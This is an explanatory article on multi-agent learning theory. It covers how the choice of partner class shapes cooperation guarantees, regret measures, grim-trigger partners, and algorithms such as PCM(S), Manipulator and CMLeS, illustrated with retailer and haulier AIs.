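# Which agents must a cooperative AI be able to work with? How the choice of partner class determines what can be guaranteed

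## What does it mean to specify the agents an AI must cooperate with?

In a multi-agent system, several agents choose their own actions and affect one another's results. These agents may include both people and software. A developer who builds all of them can decide in advance how they will work together. Cooperation is harder when an AI meets agents that someone else built, which researchers study under names such as ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination. No behavior works well with every conceivable partner, so a guarantee about how well an AI will cooperate means little unless it specifies which partners it covers.

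Suppose a retailer's AI orders stock and a haulage firm's AI schedules lorries. The firms have never shared designs, but their AIs have to agree on delivery slots every day. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), over 150 organisations back a common standard that lets agents from different vendors find each other and delegate tasks, and it is already used in supply chains and financial services. Each agent publishes a card that lists its abilities and how to reach it, but the card doesn't specify what the haulier's AI will do after the retailer's AI misses a slot. Agents from different companies will not have access to each other's source code either, as Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok note in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (2024), so the retailer's developers have to assume something about how the haulier's AI behaves.

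### Two games and their vocabulary

Two small payoff tables from Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok's paper are enough to introduce the terms. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first and the partner's second.

**The coordination game**

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| AI plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

**The prisoner's dilemma**

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D |
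|---|---|---|
| AI plays C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| AI plays D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

For the retailer and the haulier, A might be a morning slot and B an evening slot. Both programs need to pick the same slot, and both prefer the morning. In the prisoner's dilemma, C (cooperate) might mean reporting spare capacity truthfully, and D (defect) might mean understating it to get better terms.

A single round played from such a table is a stage game. A repeated game is the same round played many times with past moves visible, and the record of those moves is the history. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each move after every possible history. Examples are "always play A" and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Any learning algorithm is also a strategy, since it turns a record of past moves into a next move. The partner is the other agent,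 whether its interests agree with the AI's or conflict with them. Much of the literature uses "opponent" instead, which Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006) explicitly use as a neutral term in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*.

The best response to a partner strategy is whichever strategy earns the most against it. If the haulier's AI always plays B, the best response is B, which earns 1 a round, even though both firms would prefer the morning. An agent's security value is the most it can be sure of earning whatever the partner does. In the prisoner's dilemma that is 1, by defecting. In the coordination game any fixed move might earn 0, but an AI that plays A a third of the time and B otherwise averages 2/3 against either move, and no other mixture guarantees more.

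A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the coordination stage game, (A, A) and (B, B) are equilibria, while (D, D) is the only equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome is better for one agent without being worse for the other. (B, B) is not Pareto efficient, and neither is (D, D), because both agents would do better at (C, C).

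If morning and evening had been equally good, the two programs would have needed a convention, an arbitrary shared choice among equally good ways to cooperate. Current language models have trouble with conventions. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had them play a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by switching a light on or leaving it off, which doesn't affect the score, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, used "light on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, took it to mean dog, and each model treated its own reading as the natural one.

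Gemini 3 Pro coordinated in self-play, where its partner was a copy of itself. In cross-play, where the partners were trained separately, the models scored well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed by removing the wall. Newer models are not reliably better. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol takes the safe option far less often than GPT-5.2.

### Two kinds of regret

Raw payoffs are a poor measure of how well an AI did, since some partners leave little to earn. Researchers therefore compare what the AI earned with what it could have earned, and call the shortfall regret. External regret is how much more the best single move would have earned if the partner's moves had stayed the same. Policy regret is how much more an alternative strategy would have earned, counting how the partner would have reacted to it. The two can disagree completely, as 100 rounds of the prisoner's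 dilemma against tit-for-tat show:

| AI's strategy | Total earned | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Always defect | 102 | 0 | 98 |

The policy regret in the table uses the better of these two strategies as the alternative. An AI that always cooperates gets 100 cooperative moves from its partner. Defecting against those moves would have earned 300, which gives an external regret of 100. But tit-for-tat would not have kept cooperating in reply to defection. An AI that always defects earns 3 once and then 1 in each of the remaining 99 rounds, and its external regret is zero because defecting was the best reply to the moves it provoked.

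Arora, Dekel and Tewari define policy regret in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) to deal with this. They observe that an algorithm can lower its external regret merely by making the alternatives look bad. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues use the tit-for-tat case in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) to motivate a broader version, in which the alternative strategy may also react to the history and change over time. They prove that keeping this regret low requires limits on the memory of both the partner and the alternative strategy.

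External regret is still used to define a consistent agent, whose average external regret must be low against every partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, D earns exactly 1 more than C whichever move the partner makes, so an agent's external regret equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated, and a consistent agent has to defect nearly all the time.

Two agents are compatible if together they do about as well as they would in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both. In the coordination game, this means a payoff of about 2 each. Loftin and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, define compatibility by the equilibria of the stage game, so even two agents that defect forever in the prisoner's dilemma are compatible. Powers and colleagues make the stricter requirement that an algorithm's payoffs in self-play be Pareto efficient over all outcomes of the game, which rules out permanent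 defection.

### The parts of a guarantee

A partner class is the set of partner strategies for which a designer claims a guarantee. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2004), made this class a parameter of their criterion for learning agents, whereas earlier criteria had often left it implicit. They also required a minimum payoff against all other agents and set a requirement for self-play. Shoham, Powers and Grenager, in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (2006), argue that the choice of class needs a justification, so a designer cannot just pick whichever partners make the proof easy.

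In *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), with AIs "designed by other companies" in mind, argue that developers must specify the types of partner before they can guarantee anything. Developers will often have to do this with little or no data on how those partners behave. The paper proposes a population of consistent, mutually compatible agents, an idea that *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) has since brought into work on chatbots.

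Besides the partner class, which we can write as Φ, a guarantee needs a benchmark, a time allowance and a probability of failure. Put together, it has roughly this form:

$$\Pr\left[\text{average payoff over } T \text{ rounds} \ \ge\ B(\phi)-\varepsilon\right]\ \ge\ 1-\delta \quad \text{for every } \phi\in\Phi \text{ and every } T\ge T_0$$

Here B(φ) is the benchmark against partner φ, for instance what the best response to φ would earn, and ε is how far the AI may fall short of it. T₀ is the number of rounds before the guarantee applies, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

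For example, the class might contain two partners for the coordination game, one that always plays A and one that always plays B, with the best response as the benchmark. The retailer's AI plays A in the first round and afterwards copies the move it saw its partner make. It loses nothing against the A partner but loses the first round against the B partner, so over T rounds with B it averages 1 − 1/T, compared with 1 for the best response. It needs 100 rounds to come within a margin of 0.01, and it never fails, so δ is 0. If the class also included partners that choose at random each round with some unknown bias, an unlucky run of moves could mislead the AI, so δ would have to be above 0.

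The order of the choices matters a great deal. The designer fixes the AI's strategy first, without knowing which partner will turn up, and the inequality must then hold for every partner in the class. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, write the demand as a single strategy π\* whose worst regret over all partners is zero or less:

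$$\sup_{\phi}\, R(\pi^*,\phi)\ \le\ 0$$

If the designer could see the partner before choosing the AI's strategy, the requirement would be trivial, because every partner has a best response (or something arbitrarily close to one) and the designer could simply choose it. An AI whose strategy is fixed first can still adapt, because "work out who this is, then respond" is itself a strategy. But it has to work out who the partner is during play, and it bears any losses that result.

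### What a broader class costs

In a one-round coordination game with N labels, the AI earns 1 if it and its partner name the same label and 0 otherwise. If the class contains only partners that say "label 3", the AI can guarantee a payoff of 1 by saying "label 3".

Now suppose the class contains m partners, each using a different label. The AI's probabilities for these labels sum to at most 1, so at least one label has a probability of at most 1/m. Against the partner that uses that label, the AI earns at most 1/m on average, so no strategy can guarantee more. Choosing evenly among the m labels achieves this guarantee, because it earns exactly 1/m on average against every partner. The best guarantee is therefore 1/2 with two possible labels, 1/10 with ten, and 1/N when the class allows all N labels.

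Repeating the game almost eliminates this loss. If each partner sticks to its label, the AI sees the label in the first round and matches it from then on, as in the delivery example. But against a partner that names labels at random, every strategy averages 1/N however long the game lasts. Adding that partner to the class limits any guarantee on raw payoff to at most 1/N. It does not weaken a guarantee on regret, because even the best response to a random partner averages only 1/N.

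### Two partners that never forgive

One might conclude that a broad class is affordable as long as the game is long enough. An example from Loftin and Oliehoek shows otherwise, with a class of only two partners. The AI can play left or right, and the partner can play left, right or safe. The AI's payoffs are:

| | Partner plays left | Partner plays right | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI plays left | 2 | 0 | 1 |
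| AI plays right | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One partner plays left as long as the AI has only played left, but after a single right it plays safe in every later round. The other does the same with left and right swapped. Game theorists call such strategies grim triggers. Each partner is easy to satisfy, since the AI earns 2 a round by always playing left with the first and always playing right with the second.

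Let p be the probability that the AI opens with left. Against the partner that insists on left, the AI can reach a long-run average of 2 if it opens with left, but gets only 1 if it opens with right, because the partner then plays safe forever. Its expected average is therefore at most 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. Against the partner that insists on right, it is at most p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p by the same reasoning. These two limits add up to 3, so the AI cannot average more than 3/2 against both partners. It achieves 3/2 against each by tossing a fair coin to choose its opening move and then sticking with that move, which is half a point less than the best response to each partner would achieve.

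Learning does not help here because it comes too late. The partners' first moves differ, so after one round the AI knows for certain which of them it faces, but by then it may already have made the unforgivable move. Over 100 rounds, a correct opening can earn 200 and a wrong one at most 99. External regret barely reflects this difference. If the AI opens with left against the partner that insists on right, and stays with left, it has an external regret of 2 and a policy regret of 101.

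Powers and colleagues had described a similar pair for the prisoner's dilemma. One partner cooperates until the AI defects and then defects forever, and the other cooperates until the AI *cooperates* and then defects forever. With the payoffs above, the best response earns 2 a round against the first partner and 3 against the second, and a wrong opening leaves a long-run average of 1 against either. The best opening now depends on the benchmark, so two designers who agree on the partner class could still build different AIs. An AI that maximizes its worst-case payoff should open by cooperating with probability 2/3, which secures an expected 5/3 a round against either partner. If the goal is instead to minimize the worst-case regret, that probability falls to 1/3, which holds the regret to 2/3.

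Loftin and Oliehoek think an agent could well retreat to a mediocre "safety" strategy when its partner behaves unexpectedly at the start, though they grant that grim triggers may look odd in a cooperative setting. A haulier's AI that moves a customer to rigid standard terms after one missed slot would be making a similar retreat. The problem does not depend on there being only two partners. Arora and colleagues show that for any strategy there is a partner that punishes one particular first move forever, and against that partner the AI's policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

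A designer can respond by changing the benchmark or by narrowing the class of partners. Powers and colleagues change the benchmark by allowing an initial period of exploration and then comparing the AI only with the best payoff it can still reach. The weakness is that an AI that has set off the trigger in the example meets this benchmark by earning 1 a round, although it could have earned 2. Loftin and Oliehoek mostly narrow the class by leaving out partners that never forgive, and they prove that even then no learning algorithm succeeds with every partner that remains.

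## What can be guaranteed when partners have fixed strategies or short memories?

The strongest guarantees cover partners that behave very simply. A partner with a fixed strategy draws its move from the same probabilities every round, whatever has happened so far. "Always play A" is a fixed strategy, and so is "cooperate with 60% probability each round". Tit-for-tat is not, because its next move depends on what the AI just did.

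### Three requirements

Powers and Shoham proposed in 2004 that a learning algorithm should meet three requirements, each to within a margin ε and with probability at least 1 − δ. The table uses the names that Powers and colleagues later adopted. Its last column shows what each requirement means in the prisoner's dilemma if the partner class contains all fixed strategies.

| Requirement | Partner | What the AI must earn on average | Example |
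|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted optimality | Any member of the class | As much as the best response to that partner | 2.2 against a partner that cooperates at random in 60% of rounds |
| Auto-compatibility | A copy of the AI | A Pareto efficient pair of payoffs | 2 for each copy |
| Safety | Anyone at all | The security value | 1 |

The 2.2 comes from defecting every round, which earns 3 in 60% of rounds and 1 in the rest.

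Powers and Shoham also require that the number of rounds before the guarantee applies grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the game. Their two-player algorithm, MetaStrategy, needs a number of rounds proportional to (b/ε)³/δ, where b is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. Halving the margin ε therefore takes eight times as many rounds.

Self-play has its own requirement because the designer controls both sides and can ask for more than a best response. The game of Chicken shows how much more:

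| | Partner dares | Partner yields |
|---|---|---|
| AI dares | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| AI yields | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

The 2004 version required only that the copies be compatible. In Chicken that means a payoff of at least 1, which an agent can get without cooperation by always yielding. Auto-compatibility is stricter, so two copies that always yield fail it even though they earn 2 each, because they could average 2.5 by taking turns at daring.

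### More than two agents

In a larger group, the AI may face partners from inside and outside the class at the same time, along with copies of itself. Powers and colleagues handle this with a criterion called guarded optimality, which divides the players into those that run the algorithm, those in the target class, and everyone else. A set of payoffs for the copies is enforceable if it gives each copy at least its security value and the copies can together secure it whatever the players outside the class do. An algorithm is guardedly optimal if, after some opening period and with probability at least 1 − δ, the copies earn payoffs that no enforceable set improves on by more than ε.

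Suppose a warehouse's AI runs the same algorithm as the retailer's. If the haulier's AI has a fixed strategy, the other two can plan around that strategy. If the haulier's AI is outside the class, the guarantee covers only what the other two could secure if it acted to harm them as much as possible. With two players, guarded optimality reduces to the three requirements in the first table.

The criterion allows an opening period because some partners, like the two described earlier, are unforgiving, and it compares the AI only with what it can still achieve afterwards. Fixed partners never react, so the AI loses only what it fails to earn while experimenting, and the average loss per round becomes small in a long game. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an AI that experiments for 500 rounds can lose at most 500 in total, or an average of 0.025 per round over 20,000 rounds.

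### How PCM(S) works

Powers and colleagues designed PCM(S) to meet the criterion for fixed partners. The name stands for "partition, coordinate and monitor", and the S for "stationary", the usual technical word for a fixed strategy. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Signal. Each copy plays one move for a set number of rounds and then a different move for the same number of rounds.
2. Partition. The AI compares how often each other player made each move in the second half of this period with how often it did so over the whole period. A copy's second move makes up all of the second half but only half of the whole, a difference of 0.5. For a fixed partner the two frequencies should be nearly equal.
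3. Simplify the game. The AI replaces the fixed partners with the average effect of their moves. If no other players remain, it plays whichever move has the highest expected payoff from then on.
4. Coordinate. If other players do remain, the AI provisionally treats them all as copies. It looks for a repeating cycle of moves that gives the copies the highest total payoff while leaving each with at least its security value. Several cycles may tie. In Chicken, taking turns at daring yields a total of 5 a round, and so does letting the same agent dare every time. Each copy therefore switches now and then to a cycle that more of the others are following, but rarely enough that two copies are unlikely to switch at once.
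5. Monitor. If some copy's payoff falls too far below what the cycle should yield, the AI searches for the smallest group of players whose departures from the plan would explain the shortfall. It marks them as non-cooperating and coordinates again with the rest.
6. Fall back. Once nobody is left to cooperate with, the AI plays the strategy that secures its security value in the simplified game.

The signal doesn't have to be very long. With two players, two moves and a threshold of 0.25 for the difference in frequencies, the formula in the proof gives 237 rounds in each half for the AI to classify its partner correctly with 99% probability. The length of the opening period grows polynomially in the number of players, the number of moves, 1/ε and 1/δ. The computation per round can grow exponentially with the number of players, but PCM(S) played 200,000 rounds of a four-player game with three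 moves each in under a second on a 2.4 GHz machine of the time.

### When the class is too narrow

A learner that considers only fixed strategies estimates how often its partner makes each move and plays the best reply to those frequencies. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply is to defect whatever the frequencies are, so against tit-for-tat the learner does as badly as the AI that always defected in the earlier regret example, earning about 1 a round instead of 2.

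The learner will never detect the mistake from its data, because a fixed partner that almost always defects would produce much the same record. It also still meets its guarantee, because tit-for-tat is outside the class. Only the safety requirement applies, and a payoff of 1 equals the security value.

PCM(S) avoids this trap because tit-for-tat repeats the signal one round late, which is close enough to pass for a copy. The cycle with the highest total payoff is then mutual cooperation, which tit-for-tat also plays. This outcome is a lucky side effect of the signal, and the guarantee for fixed strategies does not cover it.

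### Partners with short memories

Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, widened the class to partners whose move probabilities depend only on the last k rounds. Tit-for-tat belongs to this class with k = 1. Some such limit is necessary because, if a partner's behavior could depend in any way on the entire history, the AI would see each history only once, and what it learned after one history might not apply to the next.

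Against a known partner of this kind, the AI faces a standard planning problem. The last k rounds form the current state, and each move earns a payoff and leads to a new state. For example, defecting when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate earns 3, but leads to a state in which tit-for-tat is about to defect. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that, in games where later payoffs count for less, some best response depends only on the last k rounds, so the AI would gain nothing from a longer memory than its partner's.

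An AI may not know which short-memory strategy its partner is using. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) considers this case, with the partner's strategy drawn at random from several. The best response is then generally hard to compute, and it varies over time in a way that no finite-memory strategy can reproduce.

The larger problem is the number of histories to learn about. With two agents and two moves each, a round has 4 possible outcomes, so there are 4ᵏ possible histories of k rounds. A third agent raises this to 8ᵏ.

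| Rounds remembered (k) | Histories with two agents | Histories with three agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,073,741,824 |

At one delivery slot a day, the retailer's AI would need almost three years to see every five-round history once, and about 2,900 years to see every ten-round history. It can't safely skip any, because a partner might be generous after only one of the 1,024 five-round histories and hostile after all the others. *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (Masoumian and Wright, 2024) proves that, whatever algorithm the learner uses, its worst-case regret grows exponentially with the length of the partner's memory.

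The AI can lose more payoff while learning about a partner if that partner makes some moves only rarely. Powers and Shoham describe a partner that punishes defection in the prisoner's dilemma, then returns to cooperation with a small probability after each round in which the AI cooperates. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the AI must cooperate for 1,000 rounds on average before it sees any sign that this partner differs from one that always defects. In each of those rounds, it earns 0 when it could have earned 1 by defecting.

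If the probability is zero, the partner is a grim trigger. The rule "cooperate only if we both cooperated last time" can keep a punishment going forever with a memory of one round, so even the class with k = 1 contains unforgiving partners. Guarded optimality deals with them by lowering the benchmark. A designer who doesn't want to do that has to restrict the class. Powers and Shoham suggest limiting it to partners that react only to the AI's moves, not their own, or to partners that make every move with at least some minimum probability λ after every history.

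A small λ can make the training period very long. In the earlier paper, its length depends on the number of histories divided by λ. Powers and colleagues later allowed for a worse case, in which the AI can reach a history only through a long chain of unlikely moves by its partner. The opening period could then depend on 1/λ raised to the power of the number of histories. For two agents with two moves each and λ = 0.1, this factor is 10,000 when k = 1 and 10¹⁶ when k = 2. Powers and colleagues call their assumptions extremely pessimistic and expect small values of k to be manageable in practice.

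### Teaching a partner

A partner that reacts to the AI is also one that the AI can influence. Powers and Shoham illustrate this with the following game:

| | Partner plays left | Partner plays right |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| AI plays down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Playing down earns the AI 1 more than playing up, whatever the partner does. But a partner that learns will respond to down by playing left, which leaves the AI with 2. If the AI sticks to up, the partner learns to play right and the AI gets 3. An AI that only works out the best reply to its partner's current behavior will never discover that sticking to up earns more.

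Manipulator, the algorithm in the same paper, therefore begins by teaching its partner, using a version of Godfather, a strategy Littman and Stone proposed in 2001. Godfather picks an outcome that gives both agents more than their security values and plays its own part in it. If the partner deviates, Godfather holds the partner to its security value until the partner plays its part again. In the prisoner's dilemma, with mutual cooperation as the target, this amounts to tit-for-tat.

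While it teaches, Manipulator mixes in other moves to count the partner's moves after each history of length k. If the counts are consistent with a short-memory partner, it computes and plays the best response. Otherwise, it keeps teaching if the partner has been following the target. If the partner hasn't, it plays the best reply to the partner's past moves. It switches to its security strategy whenever its average payoff drops too low.

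Powers and colleagues added both ideas to the PCM family. PCM(A) (A for "adaptive") extends PCM(S) with a best-response step for short-memory partners, and it meets guarded optimality for any number of players. TPCM(A) also starts with a teaching phase, and it works only for two players. Where PCM(A) would settle for the security value, TPCM(A) returns to teaching if teaching worked earlier. Otherwise, it plays the best response to the short-memory strategy that seems to fit the partner best. Either way, it monitors its average payoff and falls back if that drops below the security value.

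### When the length of memory is unknown

PCM(A) has to learn about histories as long as the longest memory in its class, even if its partner remembers only one round. *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2010) introduces an algorithm, CMLeS, to avoid this waste. CMLeS needs only an upper limit on the partner's memory length and works out the true length during play.

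The algorithm keeps a separate model of the partner for every memory length from zero up to the limit, and compares each model with the next longer one. If remembering another round changes the predictions by more than chance would explain, the shorter model is missing relevant history. The algorithm picks the shortest model whose predictions would not change significantly if it remembered any more rounds.

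In an example from the paper, a partner plays move a with probability 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 or 0.7, depending on which of four outcomes occurred in the last round. A model with no memory has to predict the same probability every time, and its best prediction, 0.45, is off by 0.25 after two of the four outcomes. If the partner's memory is at most ten rounds long, the paper's formula implies that about 1,060 observations after each of the four outcomes are enough to identify the memory length with roughly 99% probability.

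The reduction can be very large. *Multiagent learning in the presence of memory-bounded agents* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2013) gives a bound on learning time that, for a partner that remembers one round, grows with the number of one-round histories, which is 4, and only with the cube of the upper limit on memory. With the same limit of ten rounds, PCM(A) would have to explore about a million histories. The bound is still far from practical because it also grows with 1/ε⁷, so halving the margin ε multiplies it by at least 128. It also depends on how long the AI must follow a plan before its average payoff settles, which can be a very long time with a partner that rarely makes certain moves.

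Chakraborty and Stone used a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which the other two players defected if the AI had defected in any of the last five rounds. The upper limit on memory length was ten rounds. The algorithm found the true memory length in about 2,000 rounds and played almost optimally after 16,000 rounds in the 2010 paper and 20,000 in the 2013 paper. When the partners followed this rule only half the time and otherwise moved at random, it needed about 30,000 rounds. PCM(A) did much worse because it was still moving at random to visit all 8¹⁰ histories.

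These results provide little evidence about the guarantee itself. The number of observations that the theory requires was too high to be practical, so for the 2013 tests Chakraborty and Stone used 20 per history and left out the occasional exploratory phases that their proof relies on.

CMLeS also guarantees less than PCM(A) in self-play. Its copies are guaranteed only to converge to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, so two copies in the prisoner's dilemma will end up defecting forever, whereas two copies of PCM(A) would cooperate.

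After publishing the 2010 paper, Chakraborty and Stone found that their algorithm could fail the safety requirement. It could settle on a short-memory model even when no such model fit the partner, and then earn less than its security value indefinitely. The corrected version checks its average payoff at intervals and, if the average has fallen too low, plays the security strategy until the average is close enough to the security value. For example, an AI that has averaged 0.5 below its security value for 100 rounds needs another 400 rounds of safe play to bring its average within 0.1 of that value.

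Masoumian and Wright have since found another way to handle unknown memory length. They run one learner for each possible length and drop any that falls short of its theoretical guarantee. Not knowing the length multiplies the regret bound only by the number of candidate lengths. Unlike PCM(A) and CMLeS, their method doesn't require the AI to know its partner's payoffs. But each extra round that the partner actually remembers multiplies the bound by about 8 in a two-move game, other things being equal. The guarantee also excludes unforgiving partners, as Chakraborty and Stone's does.

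### Results on the GAMUT games

Powers and his co-authors tested their algorithms on GAMUT, which generates random games from 34 basic classes. In the 2004 tournament, 11 algorithms each played all the others and themselves for 200,000 rounds, and the results cover the last 20,000. MetaStrategy earned more than any other algorithm against every partner except itself.

MetaStrategy gained this lead against partners that were themselves learning, where it was guaranteed only its security value. Its targeted guarantee can't explain the lead, because that guarantee covered fixed partners, and against those all the learning algorithms did equally well. The exception was a "bully", the algorithm that did best against MetaStrategy. A bully commits to the strategy that gives it the highest payoff once its partner gives in. MetaStrategy always gave in, so the bully got the better outcome in games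 like Chicken. Powers and colleagues note that the safety requirement itself gives a partner an incentive to always dare.

Manipulator had the best average in nearly every game in its own tournament. It did especially well against short-memory partners and had the highest score in self-play. Against learners outside the target classes of both algorithms, MetaStrategy was slightly ahead, mainly because Manipulator must explore during part of the opening. Manipulator was also weaker in purely competitive games such as rock-paper-scissors, where it has no deal to offer. In the prisoner's dilemma, plain Godfather beat it because Godfather signalled more clearly and waited longer for the partner to adapt.

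PCM(S) gained most from coordinating with copies of itself. The table shows average payoffs in self-play, in games whose payoffs run from −1 to 1. Q-learning here is a simple method that estimates each move's value from the rewards it has received. GIGA-WoLF is a learner with low external regret.

| Algorithm | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCM(S) | 0.496 | 0.675 | 0.559 |
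| Q-learning | 0.400 | 0.550 | 0.340 |
| GIGA-WoLF | 0.374 | 0.411 | 0.255 |
| Security strategy | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.023 |

A single PCM(S) agent facing two copies of another algorithm did less well, since it often had no partner to cooperate with and fell back on its security strategy. In two-player games, TPCM(A) had the most consistent results, and its lead over PCM(A) came from games with partners outside the class, where teaching helped. The versions tested assumed a memory of one round; assuming two improved the results slightly but made training take much longer.

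Counting only the last tenth of a game leaves out what an agent loses while it learns. A retailer and a haulier who agree on one slot a day would take almost 500 years to reach the rounds that counted in a 200,000-round tournament. When Powers and colleagues cut four-player games to 5,000 rounds, the average for PCM(S) fell only from 0.272 to 0.259, still above GIGA-WoLF's 0.223. But 5,000 daily rounds would still take more than 13 years.

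Tests that designers run on their own algorithms should also be read with caution. Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, point out that most experiments in the field were small and served to promote a new method. Their much larger comparison included MetaStrategy and another algorithm with a target class. In it, plain Q-learning, which does not model its partner, outperformed many of the more complicated algorithms.

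### Partners that a short memory cannot describe

Many ordinary strategies depend on more than any fixed number of recent rounds. Suppose the haulier's AI ignores a customer's first missed slot but answers every later one with a day of worse terms. After a long run of punctual deliveries, the last k rounds look the same whether or not the customer has ever missed a slot, but the AI will punish the next miss only if there was an earlier one. No value of k is large enough for this rule, although a program with three internal states could carry it out.

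Powers and colleagues suggest extending their algorithms to partners of this type, which computer scientists call finite automata. They expect similar guarantees to be possible under similar restrictions, but the AI would have to infer the partner's internal states, which it can't observe, and this is a hard computational problem. Most learning algorithms are also outside the short-memory class. A Q-learner's estimates reflect every reward it has received, so its next move can depend on rounds from long ago.

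## What if partners remember everything but forgive or gradually forget?

To cover partners that learn, a designer has to replace the limit on how far back a partner can remember with some other limit. One option is to let the partner remember everything but require it to forgive within a fixed time. Another is to require that its memory fade, so that old rounds affect its behavior less and less. Either limit excludes the grim trigger, but each also excludes some ordinary partners.

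### Why the measure of regret has to change

External regret measures how much better the AI would have done with different moves if the partner had still reacted to the moves the AI actually made. Arora and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that this situation is impossible. Policy regret instead assumes that the partner reacts to the different moves.

Policy regret looks like the stricter measure, so one might expect an AI that keeps it low to have low external regret too. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, give a counterexample in which the AI's payoff depends on its own last two moves. Making the same move a third time pays 1/2, switching after two equal moves pays 1, and any move after two different ones pays 0. Over 100 rounds, not counting the opening two:

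| AI's moves | Total earned | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A, … | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A, B, A, B, … | 0 | 0 | 50 |

With exactly these payoffs, repeating A, A, B, B leaves no regret of either kind, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that no sequence of moves keeps both low. The sequence earns 1 and 0 in turn, which also averages 1/2. The conclusion does hold if a switch earns slightly less than 1, say 0.9, because the round after every switch earns 0.

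To keep policy regret low, an AI has to repeat a move long enough to see how its partner reacts. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat and tests each move for s rounds. If it switches from defecting to cooperating, it earns 0 in the first round and 2 in each later round. If it switches from cooperating to defecting, it earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round. Defection looks better in trials shorter than four rounds. At four rounds, both moves average 1.5 per round, and at five, cooperation averages 1.6 and defection 1.4.

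The 2012 paper by Arora and colleagues turns this into a general method. It takes any algorithm with low external regret, makes it repeat each move for a block of rounds, and gives it only the block's average payoff. If the partner reacts only to the AI's last m moves, the bound on policy regret over T rounds grows in proportion to T^(2/3). With two possible moves, m = 1 and payoffs between 0 and 1, a game of a million rounds needs blocks of 47 rounds, and the bound is about 0.04 per round. For a game of 1,000 rounds, it is about 0.43 per round, which guarantees very little.

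Later work proved that T^(2/3) is the best possible rate against arbitrary partners with limited memory. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) lowers the rate to about √T for partners whose way of reacting never changes and who respond to a small change in the AI's strategy with only a small change in their own. The result extends to partners whose memory of the AI's past strategies fades geometrically. At a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, though the constant factors also matter.

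Agents with low policy regret don't always cooperate. In 2018, Arora and colleagues also showed that policy regret and external regret stop conflicting when both agents use commonly used low-external-regret algorithms, whose move probabilities hardly depend on the partner's last few moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such agents defect nearly all the time. Each still has low policy regret by the paper's definition, because a partner that barely reacts to recent moves would not have rewarded a short spell of cooperation.

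### Partners that forgive within a fixed time

Loftin and Oliehoek describe a class of *flexible* partners, which de Farias and Megiddo had assumed in work published in 2003. The designer first lists some candidate strategies for the AI, such as "always play A" and "always play B". A partner is flexible if each candidate e has a long-run average payoff μₑ that doesn't depend on what happened earlier, and if a trial of e reveals that average at a guaranteed speed:

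$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\,\text{average payoff of } e \text{ over the next } s \text{ rounds}-\mu_e\,\big|\;\Big|\;h\,\Big]\ \le\ c\,s^{-r}$$

The inequality must hold after every history h and for every trial length s, with the same constants c and r > 1/4. Because c and r don't depend on the history, the trial length needed for a given accuracy doesn't either.

Tit-for-tat meets the condition with c = 2 and r = 1. Whatever the AI did before, cooperating earns 2 a round in the long run. Only the first round of a trial can earn less, so the average over s rounds falls short of 2 by at most 2/s. A grim trigger doesn't meet the condition, because "always cooperate" earns 2 a round before the AI's first defection and 0 a round after it.

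A flexible partner can have an unlimited memory. Suppose the haulier's AI counts every slot the retailer has ever missed, and after each new miss it imposes worse terms for one day per earlier miss, up to 30 days. No fixed number of recent days is enough to predict how long the penalty will last. But a retailer that becomes punctual returns to normal terms within 30 days, however bad its record. Without the 30-day limit, the partner would not be flexible, because the time it takes to forgive would keep growing with the number of past misses.

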